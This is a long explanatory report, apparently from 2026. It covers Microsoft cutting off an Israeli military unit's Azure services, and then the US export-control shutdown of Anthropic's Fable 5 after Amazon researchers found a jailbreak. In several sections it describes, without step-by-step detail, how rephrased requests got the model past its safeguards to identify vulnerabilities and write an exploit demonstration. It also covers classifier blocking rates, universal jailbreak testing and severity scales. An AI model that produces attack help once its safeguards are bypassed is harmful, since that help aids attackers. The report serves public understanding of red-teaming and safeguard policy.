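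The promise about clearances appeared in Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry. Microsoft also committed to stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and described a channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously. But Covington's findings had not changed since September, and Microsoft still did not specify which AI services the unit had used or which of the Guardian's claims the evidence supported. The summary also left out the departures in Israel. EFF, Amnesty and three other groups had written in May to ask for the findings. The few paragraphs they received fall well short of what Microsoft had led the public to expect in August 2025.

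Israel's defence ministry remains a Microsoft customer, though perhaps a smaller one. Globes reported estimates that the ministry's computing units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, and said both sides wanted to renew Microsoft's contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*, relaying a Middle East Eye report, describes a software licensing deal signed in 2024 that runs until 2027. It is unclear whether this is the same contract.

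### How much more the host of an AI model can see

A storage service can hold a file for years without any software interpreting its contents, but a hosted model has to process every prompt. The table compares each limit on what Microsoft could see with the nearest equivalent for a frontier model.

| Where the customer works | What Microsoft could learn | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
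| Its own servers | Nothing about use | An open-weight model on the customer's hardware |
| A government cloud supplied by other companies | Nothing about use | A model on a rival's cloud |
| Storage on Azure | Amount, location, payments and dealings with staff | An open-weight model on rented machines |
| AI services on Azure | The same, plus whatever its software detects in the traffic | A managed model service |

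Suppose Unit 8200 had sent transcripts of its recordings to a managed model for translation. A safety classifier could have identified them as private phone conversations, but it could not have determined whether a caller was a suspect under a court order or a teenager ringing his mother. The volume of calls would have been a much better clue, because a million calls an hour, or 24 million a day, is far more than any list of individual suspects would produce.

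However, Microsoft disabled AI services as well as storage, and it does not mention any alert from abuse monitoring in its public accounts of the case. It cites the ministry's use of AI services without saying what they processed or whether monitoring covered them. An intelligence agency would have an obvious motive to ask for an exemption from human review. The platform would then have to rely on its software and, as in 2025, its business records.

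A host may also know about a use and be unable to stop it. According to documents described in GreatReporter's *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for Rekognition, a facial recognition service, and told Amazon beforehand. The article is strongly worded and summarises other outlets' investigations, so it is weaker evidence than the documents themselves. If the account is accurate, Amazon did not need monitoring to learn of the upload. But the article also describes terms in the Nimbus contract meant to stop Amazon and Google from withdrawing services even when Israel breaches their ordinary rules. Microsoft was freer to act because it had lost the Nimbus tender and was dealing with the ministry on Microsoft's standard terms.

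Where a platform can act, withdrawing a model should affect the customer sooner than withdrawing storage. Unit 8200 could back up its recordings before Microsoft disabled the service, but a customer cannot back up a closed model. It would have to find the same model elsewhere or use a different one.

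## Amazon's warning and the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5

In June 2026 Amazon took its concern about a model it hosted to the US government, whereas Microsoft, acting on a newspaper's findings, had cut off Unit 8200 under its own terms of service. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, in Anthropic's new Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised it with senior officials on June 11. The next day the Commerce Department put the model under export controls, which are legal limits on who may receive a technology, and by that night nobody could use it. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

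Public documents establish the dates, the scope of the order and the loss of access. The phone calls are much harder to reconstruct, because nearly every account of them comes from an unnamed person with an interest in defending one side.

### Before the release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic intended Fable 5 for the public and gave it strong safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing. The programme had begun in April with an earlier Mythos model, which could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. Amazon and Microsoft were among the programme's first members.

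The administration already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, describes another dispute, over access to Mythos. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic wanted to admit. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

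The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls at this point, about two weeks before the shutdown. A source close to Anthropic told Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had ended the telecoms company's access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If either the White House's account or the Post's report is right, officials had export controls in mind before Amazon gave them a reason to use them on Fable 5.

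It is also unclear whether the government had approved the release. Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit approval. In another Axios report, a source close to the company said only that it had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models, so Anthropic may not have needed approval. But officials complained afterwards that the company had failed to honour the order. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the order's first test (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

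### The warning on June 11

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Amazon's researchers soon got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had a call with White House officials about an unrelated matter on Thursday, June 11. He mentioned the jailbreak, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

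Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* says Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak. The two versions are compatible, since Jassy could have mentioned the finding during the day and his company could have followed up in the evening. Axios also reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

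Amazon has not publicly confirmed any of this. GeekWire credits The Information with first reporting Jassy's calls and the Wall Street Journal with reporting what he told Bessent. When reporters asked about the calls, Amazon said that for a leading cloud provider, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks," and that when such discussions occur, "we don't share the details." Amazon was describing its general practice and did not say that anyone had asked it about Fable 5. Its policy of not sharing details would also cover a warning it had volunteered.

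### June 12, hour by hour

The most precise times for Friday come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, and from an AWS status page notice that the outage-tracking site Pingoru preserved in *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Accounts of the calls come mainly from unnamed people on both sides, including a US official who spoke to Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

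| Eastern time | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An official, to Axios |
| 1 pm | The government calls and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive | Anthropic |
| That night | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick | A US official, to Axios |
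| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | AWS's notice, copied by Pingoru |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access | Axios; Herrera and Nolan |

The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 pm, and Anthropic was still running the models when it received a written order almost three hours later. AWS's notice came about four hours after the order.

Lutnick had also called Amodei on Friday, on President Trump's instructions, according to the US official. He said Anthropic had to resolve the problem fast and that a letter was on its way. Axios does not give the time of this call, so it may have been the one at 1 pm. By the time Amodei phoned back that night, he had realised the letter would effectively force him to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

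If that account is accurate, the government used an order about foreigners to remove a product from the American market too. The account is more credible because it comes from the administration's side and does not help the government's legal position.

### Why Americans lost access too

In the letter, Lutnick told Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal definition of a foreign national excludes lawful residents as well as citizens. Some early reports, however, said that only US citizens could keep using the models.

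The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans, but it said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A payment card or IP address may show roughly where a customer is, but not whether a customer in Seattle is American or Canadian.

Business customers were even harder to sort. The insurer that summarises claims letters with Claude attaches one key to all its requests, whoever sends them. If three of its 200 claims handlers were foreign nationals, Anthropic would see only that the requests came from the insurer. The insurer might know its own employees' nationalities but might not know those of an outside contractor's staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, warned that a foreign employee could also reach a restricted model indirectly, through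 an internal tool or an automated program that sent it requests. Because breaches could bring criminal penalties, the only safe way to comply that night was to switch the models off for everyone.

The order reached cloud customers through Anthropic. Commerce addressed both letters made public in June, the order and a partial exemption two weeks later, to Anthropic. AWS wrote in its notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" to support compliance with the order. All other models on Bedrock, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, kept working.

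Anthropic could presumably act alone on Microsoft's Foundry, where it runs Claude itself. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), a thinly sourced trade article, reports that Foundry and Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, lost the model at the same time as Bedrock, and that sessions already running began to fail. The evidence that Google's Vertex AI also lost the model is indirect. Anthropic said on June 12 that it was removing access for all users, and on June 30 it promised to "re-enable" Fable 5 on Google Cloud along with the other two.

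Anthropic had little choice but to involve the cloud platforms, because customers cut off from its own service could otherwise have kept using the models through Amazon Bedrock. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any supplier was still routing their requests to the suspended models.

### The letter and the powers behind it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls on civilian technology that also has military uses. It usually publishes lists of controlled items, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Lutnick used one of these letters, which Bloomberg published on June 16.

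Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies the two powers that he cited:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the US Code's title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

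Neither fits Lutnick's order easily. The military intelligence rule covers particular countries, but the order also applied to Britons and Canadians, and Lutnick did not say which military intelligence use he feared. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person worldwide on that basis.

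The statute's emerging technology power comes with requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter of June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed those requirements. They also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether he had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to act. They set a deadline of June 26, but the department does not appear to have published a reply.

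Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the letter had not required one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process. His testimony explains the usual practice for such letters but leaves open whether the emerging technology law required something more.

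### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because of a long-standing rule on "deemed exports". If a company in Texas shows controlled technical designs to an engineer from India, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the designs never leave Texas. This is why Lutnick could claim to bar Anthropic's own foreign employees.

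A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. People who use Fable 5 send prompts and receive answers, but never see the model's weights, design or code. BIS said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

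The best argument for the government is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving access starts to look like handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work back from a finished program to something like its source code, but the regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not be enough to make access to a model a release.

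Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that the models' answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop an item already on the control list. A recipe for a restricted weapon component might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items, so this argument would support a much narrower order than the one he issued.

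The government's position therefore looks strongest on Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights, and weakest on ordinary users. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He also questioned whether it could survive a free speech challenge, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

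On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order struck down, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably made the case much less urgent.

### Who approached whom

It is unclear whether officials had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model, Nolan (2026) cites a Politico report in which a source familiar with Amazon's discussions said the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. Four days later, the two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had brought up the jailbreak himself. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, wrote that a trusted partner "came forward" with it.

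These accounts could all be true if officials had asked for general feedback and Jassy then volunteered a specific finding. The evidence that he volunteered the finding is stronger than the evidence that officials asked for feedback, which comes from one unnamed source close to Amazon. People at Amazon also had a motive to stress a government request. One of its engineers told Fortune that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested at least $13 billion.

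Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call," though he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The US official who spoke to Axios in July also said the government had run its own tests, but only after it became apparent that the issue needed attention. Lutnick's letter arrived about a day after Jassy's call, which left very little time for testing.

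Anthropic says it tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others in the weeks before release. Officials may well have drawn on that work and on their earlier worries about Mythos. But given the timing, it is hard to believe they would have acted that Friday without Amazon's report. In Anthropic's own timeline, the order came after the government learned of the report.

### Whether Amazon warned Anthropic

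Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" of the jailbreak, but they give no time and name no source, so "promptly" could mean Wednesday or Friday. Security researchers usually tell a product's maker about a flaw first, so the maker can fix it before anyone else hears of it. Whether Amazon did so is important for judging its conduct.

Anthropic had a report by Friday evening, when it said in its statement that it had reviewed one that "we believe is the basis of the government's directive". The words "we believe" suggest that officials had not told Anthropic which report they were relying on, and the company said the government had offered only verbal evidence. The statement did not mention Amazon. Anthropic named Amazon's researchers in its longer account of June 30, but did not say when they got in touch. The two companies reviewed the finding together during the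 shutdown, and neither has publicly accused the other of misleading anyone.

### The other companies

Nobody has publicly identified the other companies that called officials around the same time as Amazon, and reports differ on how many there were. Axios counted at least five besides Amazon, while GeekWire, citing Axios, counted Amazon among the five. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, a Reuters report, said only that Jassy was "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns.

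The reports differ much more on what the callers said. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had all tested Fable 5 and found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Axios reported only that the others called. If six companies had each found a serious flaw, the case for acting quickly would have been much stronger. But on June 12 Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak, and its later account discusses only Amazon's. The other companies seem more likely to have passed on worries than independent test results, though this can't be checked without their names.

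### Whether Anthropic refused a fix

Sacks set out the administration's case on X on June 13. According to The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused." Business Recorder quotes him as saying that officials then issued the control "reluctantly". He argued that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety after always calling for safety to come first. He also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

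Unnamed officials were harsher. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing because "this is not a real issue". An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the company had never refused to fix anything, because the officials on the first call gave no details and only demanded that the model come down within 90 minutes. Amodei and his colleagues did argue in later conversations that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same. According to Politico, Bessent told Amodei directly that he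 was making a bad decision.

Both sides' accounts imply that Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 voluntarily on Friday afternoon and chose to argue instead. The two sides disagree about whether officials offered a repair as a real alternative. Even if officials did, 90 minutes was far too short, because the safety classifier that eventually satisfied the government took more than two weeks of joint work.

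Anthropic could have paused access while it investigated. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the episode. A pause would have meant taking a product away from customers based on a call that, by Anthropic's account, contained no evidence, but a company that took the warning more seriously might still have paused access for a weekend.

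Outside security experts mostly agreed with Anthropic about how serious the finding was, and some signed an open letter saying that other leading models had the same weakness. Sacks disagreed, arguing that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by any definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

Even people who favour export controls on AI criticised their use here. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out", because it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, called it "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that it could discourage developers from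 being open with the government about their models. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a fair and transparent process set by law.

The administration's outside defenders were fewer and mostly anonymous. A Washington policy expert told Fox Business that a company that leads the public conversation on AI safety should expect tough treatment if it seems reluctant to address a safety concern. A former Trump official said the president is friendly to business up to a point, but will force a company to make changes if it is slow to do so.

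### The report of Chinese access

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor on June 13, reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Albergotti cited one unnamed person and could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls with the company.

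Other outlets added to the story as they repeated it. Summarising Albergotti's report the next day, Nolan wrote that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Albergotti had not reported that. His source spoke of access to Mythos, the restricted model, and a user could have had that access without getting past Fable 5's safeguards.

The suspicion may have been about the South Korean telecoms company. The White House had described an organisation in a foreign country with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and Anthropic says it had already ended the telecoms company's access. If so, the suspicion concerned a customer that Anthropic had admitted and then removed, not a break-in. A fear of Chinese access would also help explain why Lutnick cited the military intelligence rule, which fits a jailbreak poorly. But no official has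 publicly produced evidence of Chinese use.

### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14. Three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, were due to meet Commerce officials the next day, and Anthropic also planned to meet the CIA and the White House's science adviser. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic initially wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and asked for more. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, became more involved as the discussions grew more technical.

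Mythos 5 came back first, although it had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100, all in the United States. Limiting access to a short list of known organisations avoided the problem of checking users' nationality, which a public model could not avoid. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

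Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, which is the language of export law. Anthropic had added the new classifier by then, but the quoted passage does not mention a jailbreak.

Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return on July 1 on its own services: the Claude app, its coding and office tools, and its developer platform. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow "as quickly as possible". Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed extending access to more of Anthropic's partners, including those abroad.

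Bedrock customers hardly had to wait to regain access. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, a Japanese developer's report, records a test at 15:50 Japan time on July 1, which was 2:50 am in Washington. Bedrock may therefore have resumed as early as Anthropic's own services. The times for the other two platforms are less precise, because *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, says only that access on all three clouds followed soon after the general return.

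Anthropic warned investors in the autumn that it could face restrictions like those of June again. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's draft share prospectus listed the June restrictions among the government actions that could damage its revenue and reputation, even if officials later reversed them.

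## How serious the Fable 5 finding was, and who should judge

Amazon has not published its researchers' report on Fable 5. The public knows its contents mainly from Anthropic, which made the model, and from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the report privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. US officials also received the report but have not released a technical analysis of it.

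### What Amazon's researchers found

Moussouris says the researchers used open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one form of request and complied with another. According to Anthropic, it then identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one.

Moussouris instead describes the code as scripts for testing whether a repair works, which the researchers obtained only after several manual steps. Both descriptions could be accurate. A common way to test a repair is to try the attack and check that it fails, so a defender and an attacker might want the same script. *Fable's Return and Fallout* is harsher, saying that Amazon's researchers obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded its publisher, sits on Amazon's board.

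Using known flaws made the model's answers easy to check. But such a test can't show whether the same bypass would have helped someone find flaws that no other tool could, and the ability to find those flaws is what makes the underlying model dangerous.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report. She co-wrote the international standards for reporting software flaws, and she advises the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she had already spent years arguing for exemptions from export controls on security tools. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model worse for defenders.

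An unnamed source told Axios that administration officials viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have helped bring on the export controls, as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune. If so, Anthropic had the report early enough to consult her before the order arrived on June 12. Kahn could not establish when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why it had tested the safeguards.

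### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. It says many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including those three as well as Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

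If that is right, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers. Kimi K2.7 is open-source, so the US government could not have withdrawn it.

About 100 security professionals supported Anthropic in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook. Kahn reports that they named several of the same models and argued that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good at these tasks". Their view carries some weight because they use these tools at work, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report.

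Anthropic's comparison has limits too. The company had an obvious interest in the result and did not say how many attempts each model needed or how much help it received. Some of the flaws were already public, so they may have been in the models' training data. More importantly, Anthropic compared the models on the flaws Amazon had used, so the comparison is good evidence that the reported results were unremarkable but much weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have made possible.

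### Why officials worried

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. According to Kahn, an earlier Mythos model was the first to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking skill. An official who learned that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards could reasonably fear that the next person would get something worse out of the model. This seems to be the best argument for the government's concern, and it holds even if Amazon's examples were unimpressive.

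Anthropic had also spent months warning about what Mythos could do. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* mentions the view that the government took the company at its word. It also cites an Axios source who said officials were bothered by a "lack of seriousness" in Anthropic's handling of the release. This complaint about the company's conduct may explain the speed of the order, but it is little evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

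Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accepted Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as "minor" at most, though Techzine admitted knowing very little about the specifics. It also repeated a claim that the National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours.

Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be awkward for the government, whose own testers would have praised safeguards that officials had thought inadequate. But the wording is Anthropic's, and a US official said CAISI and the NSA had rejected the company's first attempted fix. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still miss one kind of request.

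An outside test in July supports the claim that Fable 5's safeguards are strong overall. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance against each of four models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity or biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports none in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 in xAI's Grok 4.5. Finding one in Grok cost about $58, while FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 searching Fable 5 without finding any.

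FAR.AI built its attacks from publicly documented techniques and calls the result a minimum standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that someone found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, either before or after FAR.AI's search, that produced help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he is acknowledging that its search could miss one. The search also wasn't designed to find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a single behaviour, and Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in that category.

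### The safety margin

Safety classifiers sometimes misjudge requests, so Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier to block many that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. A user who gets just past the classifier should then reach only harmless material.

Anthropic made the safety margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. In its launch announcement, it admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. Anthropic explains Amazon's finding by saying that the researchers got into the margin but not past it.

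In a more detailed post in July, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Professionals do this work legitimately, but Fable 5 should block it until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users.
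- Low-risk dual uses, including finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block a large fraction as part of the margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and repairing known flaws, which they should allow.

Most of Amazon's finding fits the low-risk group, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is sound. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says in the same post that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic can reply that a demonstration even Haiku 4.5 could write poses little danger, but its own categories suggest that at least one answer fell outside the low-risk group.

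### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

A high blocking rate gives less protection against someone who can keep trying. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and 99 blocked requests from one account ought to attract attention. The blocking rate also applies only to the technique in the report, so the classifier may handle variations differently.

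When the new classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but if Anthropic is right about the finding, the classifier mostly redirects a harmless request to a weaker model. The classifier makes more sense as protection against what a similar bypass might get from Fable 5 on harder targets, which was the government's better argument.

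The classifier hinders legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Mercor runs its own benchmarks, and its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returning model solved 54.8% of a set of software engineering tasks at the first attempt, about 10 percentage points fewer than in June. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%. Scores on professional services tasks hardly changed, which supports Mercor's view that the classifier caused the drop.

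Those figures can be used to estimate roughly how often the classifier intervened. The June version of Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by about 19.5 points. If the affected tasks scored at Opus's average, about half of all tasks must have been affected to produce a 10-point drop. The real share could be much lower if switching models halfway through a task lowers scores further, or if the classifier mainly flagged tasks that Opus handles badly.

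In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the organisations most in need of help would never qualify for Mythos and now had a weaker Fable. She also expected that other US developers, to avoid similar treatment, would make their safeguards too sensitive. Anthropic said it would work on reducing the false alarms.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

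Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. On June 30 Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The draft that followed in July has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders consider four questions:

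- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn or find the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, graders give the jailbreak the lowest rating. Otherwise they add up the scores. They can raise the total for special reasons, such as a weakness that nobody can repair soon, but they cannot lower it.

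Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can already find the flaw.

In November 2026 the industry's Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum's framework scores almost identical criteria from zero to three and also gives priority to capability gain. The Forum stresses that a zero does not mean a developer should ignore the problem. It is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework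 before then. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a score for the finding. The table estimates the scores that each side's public arguments would imply, using the Forum's range of zero to three and Anthropic's names for the criteria.

| Criterion | What the public record contains | Anthropic's case | The administration's case |
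|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models matched the reported results, by Anthropic's account; no published test on harder flaws | 0 | 3 |
| Breadth | Several vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | A simple bypass, then several manual steps | 1 | 2 |
| Discoverability | The press described the technique within days | 3 | 3 |

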